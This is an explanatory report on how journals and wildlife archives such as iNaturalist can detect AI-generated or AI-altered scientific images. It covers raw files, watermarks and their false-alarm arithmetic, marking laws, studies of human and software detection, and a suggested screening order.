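A raw file contains the values a sensor recorded before the camera turned them into a finished picture. Microscopes and other instruments often save their measurements in their own formats. An editor who has the original file can see what changed between the recording and the published figure. In the case of the garbled ruler, the journal could compare the published photograph with the doctors' originals. If journals always asked for such files before publication, editors could find such changes before readers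 did.

Invented micrographs have become so convincing that nanoscientists have called for better evidence of where images came from. Chemistry World describes how the researcher Nadiia Davydiuk used ChatGPT to make pictures of imaginary materials, including twisted tubes called "nano-cheetos". Her group leader, Quinn Besford, couldn't tell that they were false. In a 2025 article in Nature Nanotechnology, Davydiuk, Besford and their colleagues urged journals to publish the instrument's raw files with each paper, because these would be much harder to generate than a picture.

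Campos and colleagues make a similar case for wildlife images. They want citizen-science platforms to ask for the raw image, precise coordinates, the date and time, and the animal's behaviour. They also want journals to adopt such checks for papers that rely on photographs.

Raw files can be fabricated too. Horshack put his generated picture of a pug into Nikon's raw format before the camera signed it. He is an unusually skilled photographer who was looking for a flaw, so most people who post a fake bird picture probably couldn't do the same today. But once someone writes a program that converts pictures into a particular raw format, anyone can use it. Raw files are therefore likely to become weaker evidence over time, especially for popular cameras.

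A fabricator may not need to alter the image file. A biologist could run a real western blot on one protein and label the image as showing another. The scanner's file would be genuine, and no examination of it would reveal which protein the biologist had tested.

Raw files would also be expensive to store. If each of iNaturalist's 610 million images came with a 40-megabyte raw file, the site would have to store about 24 million gigabytes. Many phone users never save raw files. It would be more practical to request them only for records that could change what scientists believe, such as the first blackbird in central Brazil, and to accept other evidence from people who have no raw files.

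Laboratories usually have the files, but others may be unable to open them. According to the University of Hamburg (2025), where one of the nanoscientists works, reading them often requires software licensed with the instrument. The group wants someone to develop a program that can open every format. Until then, journals could ask for both the original and a copy in an open format, which reviewers could at least look at.

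Mike Rossner, a consultant on image integrity, told Chemistry World that universities should store raw data where nobody can modify or delete them. If the only copy is on the author's computer, the author can change it before an editor asks to see it.

Some scientists may resist because their originals look untidy. Besford thinks journals and reviewers encourage this by expecting perfect pictures, and wants them to "get back to appreciating dirt". A few stray particles in a micrograph don't invalidate a conclusion about the chains of particles around them. If reviewers accepted that, honest authors would have less reason to clean up their figures.

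### Specimens and repeat observations

A voucher specimen is stronger evidence than any file, because someone can examine it again with methods that didn't exist when it was collected. Campos and colleagues cite Rocha and colleagues (2014), who pointed out that biologists had used specimens collected over many years to learn how a fungal disease was killing frogs and how animals' bodies were shrinking as the climate changed. A photograph of a frog is unlikely to preserve enough of the animal to test for a disease that was undescribed when the photograph was taken.

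Collecting specimens is expensive and sometimes harmful. Somebody has to catch and usually kill the animal, and a museum has to preserve it for decades. For a rare species, a small tissue sample can provide DNA without killing the animal. However, Rocha and colleagues considered tissue samples, photographs and recordings insufficient for studying biodiversity on a large scale.

A specimen also doesn't prove where it came from. A contributor to *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* notes that even a pressed plant can have a false date or place on its label. The Hastings Rarities were real birds whose stated origins were false. A digitally signed photograph with a trusted timestamp, taken before the collector picks the plant, would help confirm the date. Audiovisual Core has a field that links a picture to its specimen.

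Laboratory tests can fail in a similar way. The same thread describes observations that contradicted what biologists knew about the species, although respected people had supported them with DNA sequences. It turned out that somebody had posted the wrong sequence by mistake. The identifier who tells this story now reserves judgement on any surprising record until somebody independently repeats it.

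For many wildlife records, a second observer is the best check available. If three people who don't know each other photograph the same unusual mantis in the same forest, it can't be a product of one person's editing software. The observers need to work independently, since three accounts could belong to one person, and three friends might all copy the same mistaken name. Checking this way mostly takes travel and time. It works well for trees and lichens, which will still be there next month. A bird may leave within an hour, so a failed search the next morning is weak evidence that the first observer was wrong.

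In laboratories, the equivalent is for another team to repeat the experiment. Matthew Faria, another of the nanoscientists, argues that journals should publish these replications beside high-profile papers, because they would expose honest mistakes as well as fraud. Replications are notoriously hard to fund. Rossner thinks a near-guarantee of publication might persuade scientists to do them anyway, but concedes that this might not work for less prestigious journals.

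## Watermarks and marking by the generator

Some synthetic pictures carry a watermark that the company behind the generator has hidden in the pixels, and checking for it takes seconds. This helps curators with thousands of new uploads, who can rarely take the time to find a second observer or have an experiment repeated. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, which removes the signed C2PA record stored alongside the picture.

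### Adding a mark to a finished picture

Google DeepMind's SynthID adds a watermark to a picture after the generator has finished it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks trained together. The encoder makes faint changes to the picture, and the decoder scores how likely any picture is to contain those changes. During training, the decoder receives marked and unmarked pictures, many of them cropped, compressed or recoloured. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes.

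Training adjusts an encoder f, which marks a picture x, and a decoder g to minimize errors in distinguishing g(τ(f(x))) from g(τ(x)), where τ is a random edit. The visible difference between the original and marked pictures, d(x, f(x)), must not exceed a limit ε. A larger ε makes the mark easier to read after editing, but also easier to see.

The mark can also carry a message. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits (ones and zeros), which can identify the company or model that made the picture.

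The operator still has to decide how high a score must be to count as a detection. Gowal and colleagues compare a picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked. If k of the unmarked pictures score at least as high, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). If none of 9,999 unmarked pictures scores as high, the p-value is 1 in 10,000. The method doesn't require knowing how scores are distributed, but it can't establish a false-alarm rate of one in a million without about a million unmarked pictures.

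### Building the mark into the generator

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) builds the watermark into the generator itself. The method works on latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of a picture and then use a final network to expand it into pixels.

The researchers first train an extractor to read a 48-bit message from a picture, even after cropping or compression. They then choose one fixed message and retrain the generator's final network until the extractor finds that message in whatever the generator produces. A second training goal keeps the pictures close to what the original generator would have made. The retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor, and afterwards the generator needs no separate marking step.

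*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, describes marks built in during generation as more secure and resilient than those added afterward. Gowal and colleagues chose to add the mark after generation because one detector can then serve all of Google's models, including future ones. A built-in mark depends on the model that makes it, so a curator might have to run a different detector for every generator. Built-in marks have a clear advantage for models that anyone can download, because they don't depend on each user running an extra program.

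### Counting false alarms

An authentic photograph contains no message, but the extractor still produces 48 bits from it. If each bit has an even chance of agreeing with the generator's message, a typical photograph matches about 24. The chance of matching at least t bits is

P(t) = [C(48, t) + C(48, t + 1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

where C(48, t) is the number of ways to choose t bits out of 48.

Fernandez and colleagues keep false alarms below one in a million by requiring at least 41 of the message's 48 bits to match. About 88 million of the 281 trillion possible messages meet this threshold. An unmarked image therefore passes by chance about 3 times in 10 million, and scanning 610 million authentic images, the size of iNaturalist's archive, would produce about 190 false alarms.

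A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more marks that editing has damaged. The extractor read 91% of the bits correctly after the researchers shrank pictures to 70% of their area, and 88% after strong JPEG compression. The results below use these figures and assume that errors affect each bit independently.

| Matches required | False alarms in 610 million authentic images | Marks missed after shrinking | Marks missed after compression |
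|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 4,600 | 1% | 6% |
| 41 | 190 | 6% | 21% |
| 42 | 31 | 14% | 35% |
| 44 | 0.5 | 44% | 70% |

The assumption of independent errors seems reasonable for edited pictures. It predicts that 66% of marked pictures would still reach 44 matches after a mixture of cropping, brightening and compression, and Fernandez and colleagues found 65% at the corresponding false-alarm rate. For unedited pictures, it underestimates the misses. It predicts almost none, but they found about 1%, partly because very plain pictures are hard to mark.

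If a person will look at every flagged picture, a setting of 41 is better than 44. Checking 190 extra photographs is a small job for an archive of this size, and the stricter setting would miss more than three times as many compressed fakes. An archive that hides flagged pictures automatically has more reason to be strict.

The false-alarm figures hold only if the extracted bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Fernandez and colleagues found that their extractor's bits were biased and correlated on ordinary photographs, and had to add a correction. If ordinary photographs matched each bit 55% of the time instead of 50%, the 190 false alarms would become about 4,700. An archive should therefore test a detector on its own authentic pictures, preferably ones taken before image generators existed, instead of relying on the formula.

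Searching for several marks also adds false alarms. Ten generators with ten different 48-bit messages would produce about 1,900 in the same scan.

### How well marks survive

In their largest reported test, Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 everyday photographs and applied 30 kinds of edit, including rotation, added noise, text overlays and photo filters. SynthID's partner version found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each edit varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its harshest. The next best system, Meta's Watermark Anything, found 90.6% and 83.4%. Google's team chose the edits and designed SynthID to withstand edits like these, so the gap might be smaller in an independent test.

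The team set each detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is reasonable for comparing systems but would produce 610,000 false alarms in a scan of 610 million authentic images. An archive would need a much lower rate, and the test doesn't show how many marks SynthID would miss at that rate.

Laboratory images may be harder to watermark than everyday photographs. Gowal and colleagues had trouble watermarking greyscale, low-contrast and nearly uniform pictures, and suggest leaving some nearly uniform ones unmarked. A western blot is often a few dark bands on a plain grey background, and many X-rays and electron micrographs are also greyscale. A generated blot might therefore have a weaker watermark than a generated picture of a bird, or none.

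A watermark can also be harder to read when only part of an image is generated. Fernandez and colleagues had a model replace an average of 27% of each photograph and kept the rest of the original pixels. The extractor then read 89% of the bits correctly, compared with 99% for a fully generated picture. After a heavy crop it read 76%, or about 36 of the 48 bits, too few for a threshold of 41. This matters for cases like the Grasshopper Sparrow with the redrawn bill, where the false detail may cover only a small part of the frame. A tool that marks the whole finished file, as SynthID can, should do better.

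People can also deliberately remove a mark or forge one, and Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible.

### Which pictures have a mark

Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). Google's detector also recognises marked output from OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reports that Apple's models will follow "soon". Midjourney, which generated the anatomically impossible rat figure, isn't among these companies, though it could use a different mark.

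Until recently, few people could use the detector. Google gave it to selected journalists and researchers in May 2025, and added an image check to its Gemini app that November. Kohli (2026) announced on 7 October, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, that the detector was open to everyone as a free website.

OpenAI's public checker looks for both SynthID and C2PA data but covers only pictures from OpenAI's tools. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), organisations have been able to connect it to their software since July. For an archive, this is more useful than a website because the archive can check every upload automatically.

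OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026, so a bird image made with ChatGPT in 2025 won't have one.

Many other generators have been slower to adopt watermarking. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38%. The study predates OpenAI's decision and the start of Europe's marking rules, so the share is probably higher now.

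Marking will be hardest to ensure for openly released models, because anyone can download one, run it on their own computer and share a modified version. If marking is a separate step, nobody can make every user include it, and the developer never sees the images. Building the mark into the model would help, but not for copies downloaded before the developer added it.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the Act's timetable. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until 2 December 2026. The industry federation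 FEDIL says that companies don't have to label content published before the rules applied, so the law won't help identify most synthetic images already in archives.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a company may meet the marking duty with watermarks, metadata or another method, alone or in combination, if the result is reliable and survives common changes as far as is technically feasible. A picture can therefore be legally marked without having a watermark.

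The Act covers some generative edits to scientific photographs. The Commission includes pictures that mix human and AI material, but exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the picture or its meaning. A tool that turned an oriole into a blackbird would clearly have to mark the result. A tool that removed a branch would probably have to as well, because the law firm Covington reports that the draft guidelines treated object removal as a substantial change.

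Covington lists noise reduction as exempt from marking under the draft, and PhotoWorkout's *The EU’s Final AI-Label Rules Are Here* (2026), a photography site's guide, says the same of the final version. The exemption makes sense for holiday photographs, but it could leave unmarked the kind of edit that would mislead someone studying plumage. eBird gives the example of a tanager image in which AI sharpening and noise reduction invented feather detail.

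The Act also leaves several people in the chain without a duty:

- A birdwatcher who uses an AI tool as a hobby doesn't have to disclose it, although the tool's provider must still mark the output.
- A website that only hosts other people's pictures has no marking duty. The Commission "strongly" encourages such sites to preserve marks, but the Act doesn't require them to.
- Researchers needn't mark the output of AI systems built and used solely for scientific research. If they use the system or its pictures for another purpose, the duty applies.
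- The developer of an open-source model needn't mark anything if the model is only a component. Someone who turns it into a complete image generator for the European market does have to comply.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put a hidden label in a file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible label on the picture. They encourage but don't require watermarks. Unlike the EU's rules, they also require platforms to check uploads for the hidden label and users to declare synthetic content when they post it. The measures build on China's earlier "deep synthesis" rules, which cover content that a service edits or generates, so they probably apply to a substantial AI edit to a specimen photograph.

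California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, applies from 2 August 2026 to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in generated images and offer a free detection tool. The tool must recognise content that the provider's system "created or altered", so it should cover generative edits. From January 2027 the law also forbids large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets recognised standards. If iNaturalist counted as a large online platform, it might have to stop removing C2PA records from uploads.

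None of the three laws has a special rule for scientific images or requires journals or museums to check the pictures they accept.

### Reading the result

A positive reading is good evidence that one of the covered tools made or changed the file, but it doesn't show whether the tool made the file or only changed it. The curator should therefore ask the contributor for the original before deciding whether to hide the picture or accuse anyone of fraud.

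The reliability of a positive reading also depends on how many marked pictures the archive contains. If a scan correctly flags 8,000 pictures and wrongly flags 190, about 2% of its flags are wrong. If it correctly flags only 100 and still wrongly flags 190, most of its flags are wrong.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. OpenAI's checker reports no firm conclusion when it finds no marks, because a picture can lose them. Suppose one upload in 100 is synthetic, and half of the synthetic ones have a mark that the detector can read. A negative result lowers the chance that an upload is synthetic from 1% to about 0.5%. This adds little reassurance about a picture that already looked ordinary, and it doesn't justify dismissing an expert's doubts about one that looks strange.

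Public detectors also require the curator to send the picture to a company, which may be unacceptable for a patient's scan or a photograph of an unpublished specimen. The Commission wants detection software that can run on a user's own device and inside isolated networks, but it allows companies to offer their own tools until common standards exist. An archive that uses a detector should record the detector's name, the date and the result, and write "no SynthID mark found" instead of "authentic", so a later curator knows which generators the check could have missed.

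## Screening images by eye and by software

Many synthetic images have neither a readable watermark nor a signed record. For these images, a curator can only look for signs of synthesis in the picture itself, by eye or with software. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly on laboratory and medical images.

Sensitivity is the share of synthetic images that such a check correctly flags, and specificity is the share of authentic images that it correctly passes. Measuring both requires a test set that contains both kinds of image. The survey of invented animals by Campos and colleagues included no real photographs, so it could not measure specificity. Only 21 of the 621 people called the striped leopard fake, but someone who believes every picture would have given the same answer as the rest. The survey showed that the pictures were convincing, but it did not test whether people could tell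 them from real photographs.

### What people can see

In an online game described in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted sets of 20 everyday pictures into real and generated. The pictures came from a collection of difficult cases. Players were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and those who played again improved only a little.

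In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scientists do better with images from their own field. They used western blots and photographs of tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. They took 52 authentic images from 16 published studies and had ChatGPT Images 2.0 reverse the apparent result in each without changing the rest of the picture. This usually took 5 to 10 attempts, and they discarded the failures. The final set had 104 images, half authentic and half altered.

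The 24 reviewers had PhD-level training, more than five years' experience and regular work as peer reviewers, but no training in spotting fakes. Their average accuracy was 50.5%. They flagged 38.5% of both the altered and the authentic images, so on average their flags did not distinguish between the two. Individual reviewers varied much more in how many images they flagged than in how often they were right.

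Luo and colleagues kept only the successful fakes, so their result shows what a reviewer would face from a forger willing to try ten times, which takes little work. It doesn't measure how often a single request to ChatGPT produces a convincing blot.

A test with microscope images gave a similar result. The nanoscientists who invented "nano-cheetos" showed 250 scientists six pairs of images, each with one real and one generated. According to Chemistry World, even experts found it essentially impossible to tell which was which. The participants had an advantage over a journal editor, because they knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake and could compare the two.

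In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) came to the same conclusion about stained tissue. Generated blots may be even harder to detect. In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that their generated blots fooled specialists 81% of the time, and that existing detectors, including ones that publishers use, didn't reliably recognise them either.

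### What a warning changes

Radiologists have done better, but mainly after someone told them to look for fakes. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study led by Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at two sets of X-rays, 264 images in total, half of them AI-generated. One set mixed real X-rays of various body parts with images made by ChatGPT. The other mixed real chest X-rays with images from RoentGen, a model built to generate chest X-rays.

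At first the radiologists didn't know what the study was about. They rated the technical quality of the images in the ChatGPT set, and then the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated. After learning about the fakes, the radiologists classified 75% of the images correctly on average. Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%.

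Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, makes clear that the 41% is a share of the radiologists. The 75% is a share of their answers, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much the warning improved accuracy. The detection company AI or Not (2026) misreported the 41% in a press release, writing that radiologists had at first identified only 41% of the fake X-rays.

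Ten specialists rated a set containing dozens of fakes and didn't mention any, because they were thinking about a different question. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on real and generated X-rays alike. A doctor can correctly find a fracture in a generated X-ray, and an iNaturalist user can correctly name a generated robin, without asking whether the image is real. Like the radiologists before the warning, most peer reviewers and identifiers haven't been told to look for fakes.

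People who know about the fakes can also look for particular signs. Tordjman describes generated X-rays as "too perfect", with overly smooth bones, very straight spines, symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures. An X-ray with these features is worth a second look, but some real patients have straight spines, and future generators may produce images without these signs.

A warning can't help much if an image has no visible sign of being synthetic. Luo and colleagues' reviewers knew they were judging whether images were authentic and still did no better than chance. The difference between the two studies may be partly due to their subjects, since an X-ray shows a lot of anatomy that a radiologist knows well, while a cropped blot may show only four dark bands. The date may also matter, because the blots came from a newer version of ChatGPT's image generator.

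More experience doesn't seem to help people spot generated images. Tordjman's team found no link between years of practice and accuracy, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists looked at four pictures of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches on the skin, without knowing that one was generated. Trainees picked out the generated picture more often than senior doctors did, but a test with one fake is weak evidence that trainees are better at spotting them. When the researchers revealed the answer, the senior doctors could name biological inconsistencies in the picture, while the trainees had mostly gone by a general impression. Experts may therefore be most useful when there is already another reason to doubt an image.

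### How detectors score a picture

Most detection programs are neural networks trained on authentic and generated images. Like a watermark detector, such a program scores each image and flags those above a chosen threshold, but it relies on accidental traces of generation, such as odd textures or unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels.

Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested the first three free detectors that came up in a web search. The test used 48 fake blots made with ChatGPT in May 2024 and 48 authentic ones from papers published in 2015, before AI could have generated them. Gosselin cropped each blot to four lanes (the columns in which separate samples run) and counted any score above 50% as a flag, then repeated the test with only the two middle lanes.

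| Detector | Fakes caught, four lanes | Authentic blots flagged, four lanes | AUC, four lanes | Fakes caught, two lanes | Authentic blots flagged, two lanes | AUC, two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 46 of 48 | 22 of 48 | 0.90 | 28 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 0.90 |
| Hive Moderation | 9 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 0.51 | 2 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 0.63 |
| Illuminarty | 34 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 0.54 | 10 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 0.62 |

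AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake image a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always scores fakes above authentic images has an AUC of 1.

The results for Is It AI? show why the AUC isn't enough to judge a detector. With four lanes, the detector usually ranked fakes above authentic blots, but the authentic blots had a median score of 47%, so nearly half of them crossed the 50% line. Cropping to two lanes lowered all the scores. The ranking hardly changed, but most authentic blots now fell below the line, and so did 20 fakes. An editor who cropped a figure slightly differently could get a different result for the same blot.

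Luo and colleagues ran three commercial detectors on their 104 images. The best, AI or Not, had an AUC of 0.790, which means that given one altered and one authentic image, it would rank the altered one higher about four times in five. Is It AI? had an AUC of 0.733, and Illuminarty, at 0.485, did no better than guessing. The researchers found no threshold that made any of the three reliable enough for routine use.

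Is It AI? scored clearly lower than in Gosselin's test, but the two tests used different images. Gosselin used whole blots from a 2024 generator, while Luo and colleagues used 2026 edits of real figures and included tumours. The company may also have changed its software in between. It would be a mistake to give either figure as the detector's accuracy without saying which images it came from.

### New generators

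A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training set, and a new generator may leave different ones. In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the detection of synthetic scientific figures. They collected 72,965 real figures from papers and 150,807 synthetic counterparts made with OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro.

Nine existing detectors, used without modification, caught no more than about 15% of the synthetic figures, and most caught under 10%. They passed between 89% and 100% of the real figures, so a journal that tested one on its own back issues would see few false alarms and might wrongly conclude that it worked well.

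The team then retrained the detectors. Those trained on Nano Banana figures caught 83% of new Nano Banana figures on average, but only 49% of GPT figures. Those trained on GPT figures caught 88% of new GPT figures, but only 26% of Nano Banana figures. Training on both worked much better, and the best detector reached 96% accuracy. But when the researchers saved the test figures as JPEGs, even at high quality, that detector's accuracy fell to 72%.

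Most of these figures were diagrams and charts, many of them from papers about AI, so the exact percentages may not apply to micrographs or pictures of birds. Detectors also have difficulty with new generators on other kinds of images, though newer detectors have reduced this problem for everyday pictures. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduces the detector FOX and tests it on 14 generators that came out after its developers' reference dataset. FOX's average AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.825 to 0.888 for four other methods trained on the same data.

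Results for medical images are also somewhat encouraging. *MedForge* (2026) reports accuracy above 89% on four sets of fakes from generators that its detector had never seen, while older detectors became much less accurate. For two of those sets, however, the researchers had to take the authentic X-rays from a separate hospital collection, so the detector could have done well partly by telling the collections apart.

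### New sources of authentic images

A detector can also fail on authentic images that differ from those its developers used. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) built a detector for chest X-rays. They scored 3,000 authentic X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and set the detector's threshold so that only 5% of them exceeded it.

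On further NIH X-rays, the detector performed as intended, wrongly flagging 110 of 2,297, or 4.8%. It also caught 4,677 of 5,000 fakes from a generator not used in its training. But it wrongly flagged 568 of 957 authentic X-rays, or 59%, from a collection at Indiana University, a hospital source also not used in its training.

Saving the pictures as JPEGs also weakened detection, lowering the AUC from 0.987 to 0.841. Shahriyar and colleagues distinguish two effects of compression. It can raise or lower all the scores, as cropping did with the blots, which a curator can correct by choosing a new threshold with authentic images saved in the same way. It can also make the scores of real and fake images overlap, and then no threshold will separate them well.

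Both effects matter in practice because few curators receive untouched files. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) warns that detectors that score very well on laboratory test sets often perform far worse on pictures from social media. The image investigator Elisabeth Bik told Times Higher Education (*New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*, 2026) that heavy compression has removed much of the fine detail from journal figures by the time a paper appears. She uses two commercial programs, Imagetwin and Proofig, to find copied images and considers them very helpful for that. However, she says they often miss AI-generated images and tend to flag low-contrast images from old papers.

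### What the companies report

The companies' own figures are much better. Proofig's *AI-Generated Image Detection* gives a sensitivity of 95.41% for microscopy, with false alarms on 0.0093% of 200,000 real images, or about 19 images. For western blots, it gives a sensitivity of 97.68%, with false alarms on 0.0020% of 250,000 real images, or about five.

The false-alarm rates come from large samples, so chance can't explain them. The sensitivities are harder to judge because Proofig doesn't state how many generated images it used or which generators made them. In one outside test, image-integrity consultant Mike Rossner ran the software on the nanoscientists' article, and it missed the generated pictures. When Proofig's founder, Dror Kolodkin-Gal, ran the software on the article, it flagged one figure. Kolodkin-Gal told Chemistry World that the company deliberately keeps false alarms very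 low, to protect authors from unfair accusations and editors from too much work, and accepts that it will miss some fakes.

AI or Not similarly announced that its detector had caught every fake in the image set that Tordjman's team published, with 95% overall accuracy. The same company's detector had an AUC of 0.790 on Luo and colleagues' images of blots and tumours. Both results could be true, because whole X-rays from an older ChatGPT model may be easier to recognise than newer edits of real figures. Luo and colleagues' test is more relevant to a biologist with a suspicious blot because it included blots.

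### How many flags are right

In Gosselin's test of four-lane blots, Is It AI? flagged 46 fakes and 22 authentic images, so 68% of its flags were right. Half the images in that test were fake. A real archive would probably have a much smaller share of fakes, so a much lower percentage of the tool's flags would be right.

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 images and 100 of them are synthetic. With a sensitivity of 0.958 and a specificity of 0.542, the detector would flag about 96 of the synthetic images and about 4,500 of the 9,900 authentic ones. Only about 2% of the flagged images would be synthetic, compared with 1% of images picked at random.

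The general formula is

share of flags that are right = s·p / [s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p)]

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the prevalence, the share of the archive that is synthetic. When p is small, nearly everything depends on 1 − c, the false-alarm rate.

The images that the detector passes are more informative in this example. About 5,363 would be authentic and four synthetic, so the chance that an image is synthetic falls from one in 100 before screening to about one in 1,300 once it passes. This could help a curator assemble a small set of trustworthy pictures, if the sensitivity really were that high for the fakes in the archive.

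At the rates Proofig states for microscopy, the software would flag 95 of the synthetic images and about one authentic image, so 99% of its flags would be correct. The table compares this with three hypothetical cases in which one or both rates are worse.

| Case | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Synthetic images flagged, of 100 | Authentic images flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
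|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI?, four-lane blots | 95.8% | 45.8% | 96 | 4,537 | 2% |
| Proofig's stated figures, microscopy | 95.41% | 0.0093% | 95 | 1 | 99% |
| Misses most fakes | 20% | 0.0093% | 20 | 1 | 96% |
| More false alarms | 95.41% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Both | 20% | 1% | 20 | 99 | 17% |

A new generator affects only the software's sensitivity. As long as the company doesn't change the software or its threshold, it will flag authentic images as often as before, because those images haven't changed. If Proofig caught only nine of the 100 synthetic images from the new generator, about 90% of its flags would therefore still be right, but the other 91 would remain in an archive that the curator thought was clean.

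For the 95% sensitivity to carry over, the new generator would have to leave traces like those the software has already learned, or Proofig, which says it updates its software continuously, would have to obtain examples and retrain before the fakes arrived. The traces would also have to survive any compression and cropping of the image. And people submitting fakes would have to be unable to pick out the ones that pass. Shahriyar and colleagues found that choosing the best-looking fakes from a large pool didn't help them pass both a quality check and the detector, but the submitter in that experiment had no access to the detector. A forger who can buy a subscription to the journal's software can check each picture before sending it.

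The false-alarm rate applies to the archive only if its authentic images resemble the 200,000 in Proofig's test. Old film scans or pictures from an unusual microscope may not. Each software update could also change the rate, so the company would have to measure it again after each one.

Even with Proofig's figures, about half the flags would be wrong if only one image in 10,000 were synthetic. The number of flags is therefore a poor estimate of the number of synthetic images unless someone corrects it for the detector's errors.

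### When the flag is wrong

A false alarm that a curator reads in a few minutes can take an author months to answer. Suppose screening software gives a high score to a biologist's genuine blot from an old film scanner. The editor delays the paper and writes to the university, and the biologist has to find files from a computer that the laboratory threw out years ago. Losing a file is much more common than inventing a blot, but if the files are gone, the biologist can't prove that the experiment took place.

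There seems to be no documented case of a journal punishing an innocent author because of an image detector. Such cases would be hard to discover, though, because journals usually investigate in private. Luo and colleagues already worry that false alarms will lead to unnecessary investigations.

Several flags on one author's work don't prove that the images are synthetic. If its errors were independent, the X-ray detector would flag three authentic images in a row about once in 8,000 times at its intended false-alarm rate of 5%. At the rate it showed on the Indiana images, it would do so about one time in five. But anything in a hospital's equipment or file format that confuses the software will probably affect all of that hospital's images, so an honest doctor there could appear to be a habitual forger.

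Human reviewers can make the same kind of mistake. Faint bands, smooth backgrounds and blurred edges all occur in authentic blots, as Shao and colleagues point out, but they may look artificial to someone used to ordinary photographs.

Even when a detector correctly flags an image as AI-generated, the flag doesn't prove misconduct. The computer scientist Jinjin Gu told Times Higher Education that a real photograph may have been sharpened by AI, or may contain one small generated area, so whether it is AI-generated has no clear answer. The flagged image may also be a labelled illustration that the journal allows. Gu thinks a detector may help choose cases for closer examination but "should not be the sole basis for accusing someone of misconduct."

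### A screening order

Since no single check is sufficient, it makes sense to begin with those that take the least work and do the least harm when they are wrong. A program can compare each new image with earlier ones, read its metadata, and look for a watermark or a signed record from an AI generator. Luo and colleagues want journals to flag every file whose metadata is missing. Treating missing metadata as a sign of fraud seems too strict, since genuine images often lack it too, but its absence is a good reason to ask for another copy of the file.

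The next step is to use detection software. As with a watermark detector, the curator should first run it on a few hundred of the collection's own older images, including some from every major source, and set the threshold so that it flags very few of them. Running it on some fakes from current generators will show roughly what it misses. The curator should repeat both tests after each update.

Gosselin suggests using detectors only on papers that already look suspicious, much as doctors use some tests only on patients with symptoms. A larger share of the images tested would then be fake. If 30% of the suspicious blots were fake, 47% of the flags from Is It AI? would be right instead of 2%. But a careful forger with a clean record would never be tested. A journal whose software has a very low false-alarm rate can reasonably scan everything with it, and keep less reliable tools for papers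 that have already raised doubts.

An expert should then examine the flagged images. Luo and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for biological contradictions, such as a band at the wrong height for its protein or a tumour that grew impossibly fast. For a bird, the expert could check whether the moult fits the date. A contradiction gives the editor something specific to ask about. The expert shouldn't clear a flagged image just because it looks real. If experts were as accurate as the warned radiologists on both real and fake images, they would clear about a quarter of the fakes that the software had caught.

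The last step is to ask the contributor for the original, such as a raw file or an uncropped blot. Luo and colleagues would make this the first step and require originals with every submission. This is a good rule for a journal that can store the files, and it singles nobody out. A site like iNaturalist can't ask this of everyone, so the wording of the request matters more there. A curator who writes "Please send the original file so that we can complete the record" can get the same evidence as one who mentions AI, and does no harm if the picture is genuine. If the contributor no longer has the original, the curator can mark the image as unconfirmed and leave it out of any use that depends on fine detail, without deciding whether anyone cheated.

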